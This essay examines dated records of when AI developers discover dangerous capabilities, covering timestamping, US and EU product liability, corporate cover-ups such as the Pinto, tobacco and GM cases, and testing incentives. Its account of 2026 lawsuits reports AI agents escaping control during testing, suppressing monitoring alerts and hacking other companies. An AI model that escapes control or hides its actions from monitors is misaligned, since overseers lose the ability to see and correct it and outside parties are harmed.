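The cryptography costs almost nothing. An ordinary computer can hash a gigabyte in seconds, and a developer that publishes one root a day needs only 365 timestamps a year. Storage costs more, but not much by the standards of frontier AI. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to check that a company is running the model it advertises. It estimates that saving the data needed to recheck a model's choices takes about one kilobyte per token. At that rate, a cyber test of 50 million tokens, like the longest runs on GPT-5.3-Codex, would take about 50 gigabytes.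 Paying people to investigate gaps and review alerts is probably the larger expense.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, because test transcripts may contain working attacks or instructions for making weapons. The public root reveals none of this, and if Tarn publishes one every day, including days without tests, outsiders can't tell when it is running tests. The main risk is that someone steals the custodian's copies. Tarn could give the encrypted files to one organisation and the key to another, so that a thief would have to break into both.

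A timestamp doesn't prove that a test produced the score in the file. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers' self-reported evaluation results provide very little confidence on their own. One solution is to run the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot see or alter the computation. The processor signs a statement recording the model, the test and the result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype for Llama-3.1, an openly available model, with results going to a public registry. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for funding decisions that adds a trusted timestamp and a tamper-evident log.

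In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this kind of hardware proof was one to four years away, and doubted whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. Everyday evaluation software is further behind. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, acknowledges that its reports are currently unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit, though hashes and signatures are planned.

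*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting test results, includes a timeline from each test to its release, showing who received the results at each stage. It also has a field for whether the developer ran any evaluations that it did not report. Those answers would come close to giving a sighting date, but the developer would write them itself, after the fact. It could make them much more credible by committing to each entry on the day the event happened.

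## How the date is used in product liability cases

People injured by a product can sue its maker, and their lawyers usually ask when the maker learned of the danger. The answer can decide some kinds of claim but has no legal effect on others. American product liability is mostly state law, and California's matters most here because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered there.

These claims also require a product, and courts have only begun to decide whether AI software is one. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot go ahead, as long as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column, that courts are treating chatbots as products rather than speech.

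### Claims that depend on knowledge

A company is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable company would, given the dangers it knew or should have known about. In the earlier example, criminals attack a hospital on 30 March with Tarn 4, a model from the invented developer Tarn. A record that the engineer saw the model's dangerous capability on 20 March would help the hospital prove negligence. It would also weaken Tarn's best defence, that the criminals were to blame, because a company can be liable for someone else's crime if the crime was foreseeable.

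A company can be negligent even if it didn't know about a danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. Most tugs at the time had no working radio receiver, but a federal appeals court still found the owner at fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo and would have picked up the storm warnings. A developer that skips a cheap and obvious test could likewise be found negligent.

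Punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, are much harder to win. In California the victim must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. The conduct must involve an officer, a director or a "managing agent", someone senior enough to shape company policy. The engineer's sighting would not meet that test, but the head of safety, who heard on 23 March, four days before release, might be senior enough.

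A maker may also have to warn customers about a danger it learns of after the sale. If the attack had come on 10 April, Tarn would have had to explain what it did in the week after its committee's decision, even if the release itself was blameless. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can contact every customer or switch the model off within hours, so it would have trouble excusing a delay. A developer that has published the model's weights may not know who the users are.

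Under strict liability, a maker is liable for a defective design even if it was careful and did not know about the defect. In California, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The victim's lawyers will still show the jury any worrying test result they have, because it is evidence of the risk.

| Claim under California law | What the victim must prove about knowledge | Date at Tarn that matters most |
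|---|---|---|
| Design defect (strict liability) | Nothing | None |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | The risk was known, or science could have revealed it, when the maker supplied the product | 9 March, when a test revealed it |
| Negligence | The maker knew or should have known | 20 March, or 9 March if Tarn should have read the log sooner |
| Negligent failure to warn after sale | The maker later knew or should have known | 3 April at the latest |
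| Punitive damages | A senior person knew and consciously disregarded the danger | 23 March, if the head of safety is senior enough |

Deadlines for suing depend mainly on what the victim knew. Californians generally have two years to sue over an injury, counted from when they suspect, or should suspect, that somebody's wrongdoing caused it. The date the company learned of the danger matters if it hid the facts, because courts can then extend the deadline. Similarly, a federal law bars most lawsuits over small aircraft 18 years after delivery, unless the manufacturer knowingly withheld required safety information from the aviation regulator.

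### Litigation discovery and lost evidence

Product cases have no automatic pause on litigation discovery like the one in securities cases. In federal court, the hospital's lawyers could ask Tarn for every document about Tarn 4's cyber tests, and Tarn would normally have 30 days to respond. The documents must be relevant, and the effort of finding them must be proportionate to the case. The lawyers could also question the engineer under oath.

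Tarn must preserve relevant records, under what is called a litigation hold, once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone sues. An attack on a hospital creates that expectation, though a worrying test result usually doesn't. If Tarn's servers erased test logs after 30 days, the log of 9 March would be deleted on 8 April, nine days after the attack. Tarn would have to stop the deletion if it knew by then that criminals had used its model.

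Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to a lost log only if Tarn should have preserved it, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the engineer's message still gave the score, for example, the judge might find that nothing important was missing. If the loss harmed the hospital's case, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the hospital tell the jury about the loss. The judge may tell jurors to assume that the log was unfavourable to Tarn, or decide the case against Tarn outright, only if Tarn meant to keep the log from the hospital.

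After the games company Epic sued Google, Google continued to let employees decide whether to save their internal chats, which were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and Google lost the trial.

Rule 37(e) does not require a company to create records, or to keep them before a lawsuit is likely. It also applies only in federal courts, and the states suing OpenAI filed in their own courts, which have their own rules.

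Evidence rules give an honest company a reason to routinely record when it learns of dangerous capabilities. An opponent can use almost any of the company's documents against it, as the company's own statements. But to use a record in its own favor, the company must usually show that someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the event, as a regular practice. An explanation written after the accident will often fail that test. Federal rules also let an expert use a file's hash to certify that it is an exact copy, without testifying in person.

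### Sending findings through lawyers

Companies sometimes send bad news through their lawyers in the hope of keeping it secret. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied this privilege to what employees told a company's lawyers, but said it does not protect the underlying facts. If Tarn's engineer asked a company lawyer whether Tarn had to report the test result, her email could be privileged, but the log and the fact that she read it on 20 March would not be.

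A separate rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a hacker stole customers' data in 2019, Capital One invoked it to withhold a report by Mandiant, a security firm that the bank's lawyers had hired to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. Developers also have business reasons to test their models, so copying a lawyer on a routine evaluation report probably wouldn't protect it. A legal duty to record when they discover dangerous capabilities would make privilege even harder to claim.

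### Ford and the Pinto memo

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto burst into flames, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

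The damaging evidence dated from before the Gray family bought the car in November 1971. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could leak in a rear impact at 21 miles per hour. The appeals court cited evidence that changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles per hour. A former Ford engineering executive testified that top managers approved production knowing that the tank was vulnerable. In April 1971, a company report recommended postponing better tank protection from 1974 to 1976 to save $20.9 million.

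The "Pinto memo" that most people remember is a different document, which Ford sent to the federal road safety agency in 1973. In it, Ford estimated that preventing fuel leaks in rollovers would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million, while the benefits would be only $49.5 million, including $200,000 for each death avoided. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* presented the memo as part of Ford's reason for leaving the Pinto unrepaired.

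Law professor Gary Schwartz disputed this account in 1991. He pointed out that the memo was about rollovers rather than rear-end crashes, covered the whole American market rather than just the Pinto, and took its value of a life from the agency. The Grimshaw jury never saw it. The date alone should have made people suspicious, because a memo from 1973 cannot prove what Ford knew when it designed the car. But a reliable timestamp would not have corrected the other mistakes. A discovery record should also include the product it concerns and the reason it was written, or a later reader may connect it to the wrong decision.

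Ford faced a criminal trial in Indiana over the deaths of three girls in a Pinto in August 1978. Because of when the state's law had taken effect, the prosecution had to focus on Ford's failure to warn owners or repair the car in the 41 days before the crash. Ford argued that it was recalling the car as fast as it could, and the jury acquitted it in 1980. The judge had excluded most of Ford's older internal papers, so the verdict doesn't show how jurors would have weighed those papers against the recall.

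### The tobacco papers

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed published research for the company and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Eleven months later, Reynolds and other manufacturers told the public in newspaper advertisements that there was no proof of such a link. In July 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, another manufacturer, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In April 1994 Brown & Williamson's chief executive was one of seven who told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

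The public could compare these statements only because of a leak and a series of lawsuits. A paralegal copied thousands of Brown & Williamson's papers, which reached journalists and researchers in 1994. Minnesota sued the industry that year and used discovery to obtain tens of millions of pages. The companies settled with Minnesota in 1998 and then with 46 other states for about $206 billion over 25 years.

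The papers also showed how the companies had used lawyers. In 1979 a Brown & Williamson lawyer suggested sending scientific reports to the company's lawyers to support a claim of privilege. In 1985 he proposed removing research documents from the company's files as "deadwood", and advised staff not to make notes about it. Privilege does not cover legal advice used to further a crime or fraud, and on that ground a Minnesota court ordered the industry to hand over some 39,000 documents it had claimed were privileged.

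### General Motors' ignition switch

Some General Motors (GM) cars had an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine, power steering and airbags.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | An engineer approves the switch although it does not meet GM's specification |
| November 2004 | GM opens its first inquiry into stalling Chevrolet Cobalts |
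| April 2006 | The engineer approves a stronger switch without changing the part number |
| February 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper's crash report connects the switch to airbags that did not inflate |
| Spring 2012 | Some GM staff know that the switch can disable the airbags, as GM later admits |
| April 2013 | Lawyers for the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt, show the engineer two different switches with the same part number |
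| 31 January 2014 | A GM committee decides on a recall |
| 7 February 2014 | GM tells the federal road safety agency |

Federal rules give car makers five working days to report a defect after they determine that it is safety-related. GM's report was exactly on time if the five days began with the committee's decision, but more than a year and a half late if they began in spring 2012. A federal court had ruled in 1983, in an earlier case against GM, that the duty to report also applies when a manufacturer should have made that determination. GM admitted missing the deadline and in May 2014 paid $35 million, then the maximum penalty, which Congress later raised to $105 million. In 2015 GM paid another $900 million to settle a criminal investigation. A compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

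The unchanged part number made the defect much harder to find. GM's investigators could not understand why airbags failed in older Cobalts but not in newer ones, because their records showed the same switch in both. An AI developer that replaced a model with a safer version under the same name could create the same confusion.

Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired to investigate, reported that some GM employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. A 2008 training presentation told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "deathtrap". GM published Valukas's report, but in 2015 a federal judge ruled that his team's interview notes were privileged.

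### What the AI lawsuits allege

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, is the closest to an ordinary product liability case. Associated Press (2026) reported on 1 June that the state accuses the company of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. At a news conference, Attorney General James Uthmeier also accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the complaint alleges that the defendants pursued an AI race "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT".

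PPC Land lists ten counts in the suit, including negligence, gross negligence, strict liability for a defective design, strict liability for failure to warn, and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida could win on the design count without proving what OpenAI knew. A dated internal warning that contradicts a public statement would greatly help Florida prove the fraud count.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and that the company misled consumers. They also allege that OpenAI failed to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states call the harms foreseeable, including harms from agents that hacked other companies. Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026)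 reports that Iowa's attorney general quoted Altman's recent remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the technology's benefits. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and wants rules for the whole industry. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

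The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, concerns the Hugging Face incident. It alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. It also argues that if OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, its monitoring must have had alarming gaps. Any discovery date could therefore hurt OpenAI's defense, because an early one suggests that it ignored the danger and a late one suggests that it was not looking for it.

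According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The state therefore has to argue about what OpenAI knew without most of the internal records that would prove it.

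California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, not product liability. To win the unfair competition claim, the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, but a judge setting the penalty must consider how wilful the conduct was. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If each of 80 incidents were a single violation, the total would be only $400,000, but courts can count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, counted that way, against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh.

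In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the incident.

Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies on 12 November, asking a court to stop them from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. Much of its evidence comes from executives' public warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". The complaint also quotes a risk factor from Anthropic's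 share prospectus, as amended two days before the suit. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

A general warning is much weaker evidence than a test result. Amodei's estimate does not show that a particular model could do something dangerous on a particular day, or that anyone at the company had seen it do so. A general warning may be enough for plaintiffs who want to stop future development, since they are less concerned with any one model. A hospital seeking damages for one attack would need the test records.

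### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A maker is liable for a defective product whether or not it was at fault, so victims need not prove when the maker learned of the danger. Only individuals can claim, so a patient injured when criminals shut down a hospital might be able to sue Tarn under the directive, but the hospital could not.

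European courts have traditionally given claimants much less access to a company's documents than American courts do. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. According to the directive's preamble, the company may even have to create a new document by compiling information it already holds. A court could presumably order Tarn to produce a timeline of who saw which result, which would contain most of the information in a discovery record.

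If Tarn refuses to disclose evidence, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that the product was defective unless Tarn proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. Kierans and colleagues were unsure whether European victims would get access to developers' records, because the EU had withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. The new rules largely provide that access for injuries caused by defective products.

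A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so Tarn could not rely on the fact that nobody read its log until 20 March. The log would also prove that a test could find the problem.

### Whether candour raises or lowers liability

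VandeHei and Allen argue that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation" because the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that a danger was foreseeable. They expect company lawyers to press for less candour. Punitive damages, they write, depend on whether a company knew of a danger and released the product anyway. Kierans and colleagues, by contrast, advise developers to document every capability they discover, including unexpected ones found during training, because good records prove due care and reduce a responsible company's liability.

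The AI lawsuits support the column. According to Boone, California's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. The nonprofits used Anthropic's prospectus against it almost immediately. But California also complains that OpenAI disclosed too little. The difference between 80 incidents and 27 will probably do more harm before a jury than either number alone. OpenAI offers its published reports as evidence of good faith, and VandeHei and Allen acknowledge that developers may defend themselves this way.

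In the older cases, the most damaging evidence was usually a record of a danger that the company had failed to act on or publicly denied. Ford's crash tests hurt Ford in court because it sold the car anyway. Cigarette makers gained some protection from the health warnings that federal law required on packets. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that those warnings blocked many later claims for failure to warn, but not claims for fraud. GM habitually took few notes but still faced large penalties.

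These cases can't properly test what Kierans and colleagues claim about careful companies, since none of the manufacturers in them was careful. A company that finds a danger and fixes it is seldom the subject of a famous case. Their best direct evidence for the claim is a study of nuclear power, in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records could significantly reduce liability. But American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, and AI developers have no such cap. Kierans and colleagues propose one for developers that obtain a safety certificate.

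Both claims can be true. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous capability, and a serious accident would cost $1 billion in damages. The chance of an accident is 1% if the developer delays the release and fixes the problem, and 10% if it releases the model anyway.

| | Developer fixes the problem | Developer releases anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing in court after an accident, without a record | 40% | 40% |
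| Chance of losing in court after an accident, with a record | 30% | 80% |
| Expected damages without a record | $4 million | $40 million |
| Expected damages with a record | $3 million | $80 million |

The record saves the careful developer $1 million and costs the careless one $40 million. A developer unsure how it would behave would gain from keeping the record only if it expected to fix the problem more than 40 times out of 41. With these numbers, a lawyer could soundly advise even a company that usually behaved well not to keep records, on financial grounds. Punitive damages would make the difference larger.

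The calculation unrealistically assumes that the record has no effect on the chance of an accident. If GM had given the new switch a new part number in 2006, its investigators could have seen years earlier why only the older cars were failing, possibly before Brooke Melton died in 2010.

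## Whether dated records discourage testing

A company may prefer not to know something if knowing it would create a legal duty. A developer that finds a danger has to decide what to do about it, and a dated record makes some of those choices riskier. The developer can avoid both the decision and the record by never running the test. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for manufacturers that must reveal what they know about their products.

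### When ignorance is cheaper

Suppose a test for a dangerous capability costs a developer $1 million, and there is a 10% chance that the model has the capability. Releasing a model with the capability would cause an expected $100 million of harm, which a $20 million fix would prevent. Testing the model, and fixing it if necessary, costs the developer $3 million on average (1 + 0.1 × 20). Releasing it untested causes $10 million of harm on average (0.1 × 100). Testing therefore saves society $7 million on average, but the developer will test only if the law would otherwise make it pay more than $3 million on average.

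A developer that is liable only for dangers it actually knew about doesn't test, because not testing costs it nothing. If it is also liable for dangers it should have known about, not testing costs it 10, so it tests. This assumes that victims can always prove what a competent developer would have found. If they succeed half the time, not testing costs 5, which is still enough to make the developer test. If they succeed less than 30% of the time, it doesn't test.

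A fine for failing to test can also get developers to test, even if liability depends on actual knowledge. The fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed $3 million, so if a regulator catches one untested model in four, the fine must be above $12 million. But a developer might satisfy the regulator with a weak test. Suppose a test with weak elicitation costs $0.5 million and finds the capability only half the time. Its average cost, including fixes, is 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = $1.5 million, so the developer prefers it to the full test, and half the expected harm remains. If the developer were also liable for what the full test would have found, the weak test would cost it $6.5 million on average, and it would choose the full test.

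These figures assume that a developer faces no further legal costs after a fix. Suppose instead that a record of the finding adds $40 million in expected legal costs even after the fix, because lawyers use the record in lawsuits over other accidents. The expected cost of testing is then 1 + 0.1 × (20 + 40) = $7 million.

| What the developer answers for | Cost of not testing | Does it test if the record adds nothing (cost 3)? | Does it test if the record adds 40 after a fix (cost 7)? |
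|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge only | 0 | No | No |
| Actual knowledge, plus an expected fine of 5 for not testing | 5 | Yes | No |
| What it should have known, if victims can prove it half the time | 5 | Yes | No |
| What it should have known, if victims can always prove it | 10 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the developer would stop testing only if the record added more than 70. The addition could also be negative if the record helps the developer in court.

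### Sellers who must publish what they find

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) considers a seller that can test its product for free. If the law lets the seller keep the results private, buyers will assume that a silent seller is hiding bad results, because a seller with good results would announce them. The seller therefore tests and publishes. If the law requires sellers to publish every result, silence means only that the seller hasn't tested. The seller can then skip testing without arousing suspicion, and under some conditions it will.

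Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, added a cost of testing that differs between firms. Some firms find testing too expensive, so under a voluntary rule a firm can publish good results and withhold bad ones, because buyers can't tell it from a firm that never tested. A compulsory rule forces firms to disclose bad results too, which makes testing less valuable to them, and fewer of them test. But buyers then learn about the bad results that do exist. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule can be better for society, and they found no simple condition for telling which.

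The case for the voluntary rule fits AI poorly because the rule's benefit comes from extra good news, which leads more people to buy safe products. A discovery record is mainly for bad news and need not be public. The people at risk are also often not the developer's customers, so they cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy. The economic model also understates what society loses when testing falls, because its firms cannot use test results to make their products safer, and this is one of the main reasons for an AI developer to test.

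Strict liability removes much of the problem because it does not depend on what the maker knew. Polinsky and Shavell found that compulsory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome under strict liability. Shavell had studied accidents more generally in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to the summary of his results in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), strict liability leads a company to acquire the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on whether courts consider only the care a company took or also its decision not to find out about the risk.

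Insurance can weaken these incentives. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a company that does not know how dangerous its activity is can insure at an average price. If it investigates, it may learn that it belongs to a high-risk group that is charged more. A cautious company may therefore refuse even free information, under either strict liability or negligence. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also cite research that found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which American company directors from outside management had to pay out of their own pockets.

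Two other papers suggest which tests companies might avoid. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) found that sellers who can choose their own test are likely to settle on a simple pass or fail. An AI developer might similarly prefer a test that reports only "below threshold", which would leave no record of a near miss. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) found that a duty to disclose works ideally when owners and buyers start equally informed, but not when owners already know more than buyers before investigating. A developer that has just tested a slightly weaker model is in much the same position as those better-informed owners.

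### Which tests a record would stop

Polinsky and Shavell assume that the government can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has information, because it can issue subpoenas and question people under oath. Without a reliable record, a developer can run a test, dislike the result and later deny having seen it. A discovery record would make that denial harder, so its effect on safety depends on what developers would otherwise do with bad results.

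Suppose that testing benefits developers in ways unrelated to the law, such as by improving the product, and that they are liable only for what they actually know. Without a record, a victim can prove that knowledge one time in ten. A developer that finds the capability will then release the model anyway, because the expected damages of 10 are less than the 20 that a fix costs. Testing costs the developer 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, so it tests if the benefit is more than 2. With a record, proof is certain and releasing the model would cost 100, so the developer fixes it. Testing then costs 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, so the developer tests only if the benefit is more than 3.

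Developers that gain between 2 and 3 from testing therefore stop testing because of the record. But they would have ignored a bad result, so the public loses little protection beyond the chance that an employee would have revealed the finding. Developers that gain more than 3 continue to test, and now they fix what they find.

The result is worse if developers would have fixed the problem anyway. If victims could prove knowledge three times in ten without a record, releasing a dangerous model would cost 30, and a developer that found the capability would fix it. Testing would cost 3, or 7 if a record added 40 in liability even after the fix. Developers that gain between 3 and 7 from testing would then stop running tests that used to lead to fixes. The case against discovery records is therefore strongest if courts punish developers that acted properly on what they found.

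### Chemical companies and the 1991 amnesty

American chemical companies have had a duty of this kind since 1977. Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company that obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency's guidance currently interprets "immediately" as within 30 calendar days, counted from when an employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of the information obtains it. That trigger falls between the any-employee rule and the responsible-officer rule. Section 8(e) does not require companies to test anything.

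By 1991 the EPA believed that many companies had failed to report, so it offered a partial amnesty. A company that searched its files would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects on people and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million. The normal penalty could reach $25,000 a day for each violation. A company with 167 studies at the lower rate reached the limit and could submit the rest without paying more. More than 100 companies took part and submitted more than 10,000 studies.

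The amnesty shows that companies obtained many worrying results while they had a duty to report them, so the duty clearly didn't stop testing altogether. But it was easy to ignore, and a duty that companies expect to ignore should not deter many tests. The total may also overstate the number of hidden dangers, because companies had good reason to include doubtful studies while penalties were low.

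The amnesty could not show how many tests companies had decided not to run. In 1998 the EPA looked for basic safety data on the roughly 3,000 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest amounts. It found no public results from any of six basic kinds of test for 43% of them, and results from all six for only 7%. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that only about 15% of companies' notices about new chemicals included health or safety test data.

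The theory predicts these gaps, but a simpler explanation is that tests cost money and the law rarely required them. Before the EPA could order a test, it generally had to show either that people were exposed to a lot of the chemical or that the chemical might be dangerous, which was hard to show without test results. Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests in 2016. To separate the effect of the reporting duty from the effect of cost, researchers would need to compare these companies with similar ones that had no such duty.

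DuPont, which used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, is an example of a company that tested and kept quiet about the results. In 1981, blood tests at its West Virginia plant showed that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The EPA learned of this in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the company's papers by suing it. In 2005, DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The EPA called the fine its largest civil administrative penalty to date, but it equaled only about two days of DuPont's profits.

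Such a small penalty, imposed more than twenty years after the test, gave companies little reason to report and therefore little reason to stop testing. DuPont kept testing after 1981, and in 1984 it also found PFOA in tap water near the plant.

Private lawsuits cost far more. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 injury claims. Lawyers had used the old test results to show what DuPont knew. A company lawyer might conclude that DuPont should never have taken the blood samples, though not having the results might not have protected the company for long. Under an earlier settlement, independent scientists studied people living near the plant and found probable links between PFOA and six diseases.

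### Environmental audits

Research on environmental audits, in which companies check whether their own plants obey environmental law, comes closer to measuring whether companies look for problems. Companies complained that prosecutors and neighbours could use the results against them. Beginning with Oregon in 1993, more than twenty states passed laws that kept audit reports out of court, waived penalties for violations that companies found and reported themselves, or both. If companies had been avoiding audits for fear of creating a damaging record, plants in those states should have begun auditing more often than plants elsewhere.

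A 1998 study for the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed nearly 1,000 manufacturing plants and found no detectable effect of these laws on whether plants carried out audits. This is the most direct evidence available because the survey covered whether plants looked for problems, not only whether they reported them. However, it relied on managers' own accounts, and most plants already carried out audits. It could easily have missed a change in how thorough the audits were.

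Other studies mostly measure reporting. Since 1995 the EPA has reduced penalties for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations they discover themselves. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that companies were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, such as inspections, and if state law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Immunity may have led companies to look harder or to report what they already knew, and the number of disclosures does not show which.

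In 2004, Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico compared these disclosures with violations that the EPA had found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than pollution. Companies may have looked only for small problems, or found large ones and not disclosed them.

In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of companies that carried out audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. This may explain why privilege made so little difference, since an inspector can find a leaking barrel whether or not the company has audited the site. AI developers have less reason of this kind to test a model before release, when few outsiders can discover what it can do. They have more reason after release, when any customer or independent researcher might find the capability.

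### What has happened at AI developers

Arnold and Llerena warn that AI laws could create the same incentive. If a developer has to report only what it learns in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for it, the developer has a reason to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously. California's summaries of the risks from internal use come close to this arrangement. Arnold and Llerena also point out that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Both points follow from the incentives, but Arnold and Llerena give no example of a developer that skipped an assessment for this reason.

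No state or federal law in force requires AI developers to record when they discover dangerous capabilities, so nobody can yet directly measure how such a requirement affects testing. The events of summer 2026 are weak evidence that developers will keep looking for these capabilities even when the legal risk is obvious. Anthropic searched its old test logs after the Hugging Face attack and published what it found. OpenAI announced its provisional finding about Astra four days after 15 attorneys general had told it to preserve its records. But both companies were under intense public attention, and a developer that cut back on obscure tests would have attracted much less notice than one that refused to search its logs.

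Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep testing but write less down, as some General Motors staff did at safety meetings. In 2008 Google managers, citing several legal and regulatory matters, told employees to think twice before writing about sensitive subjects. That instruction did not concern AI tests, and no similar one about dangerous capabilities has become public. A duty to keep records would make such omissions illegal but could also encourage people to discuss a result aloud before anyone records it.

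A dispute at OpenAI raises the question of whether staff feel free to pass on what they find. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI publicly confirmed this a week later. According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

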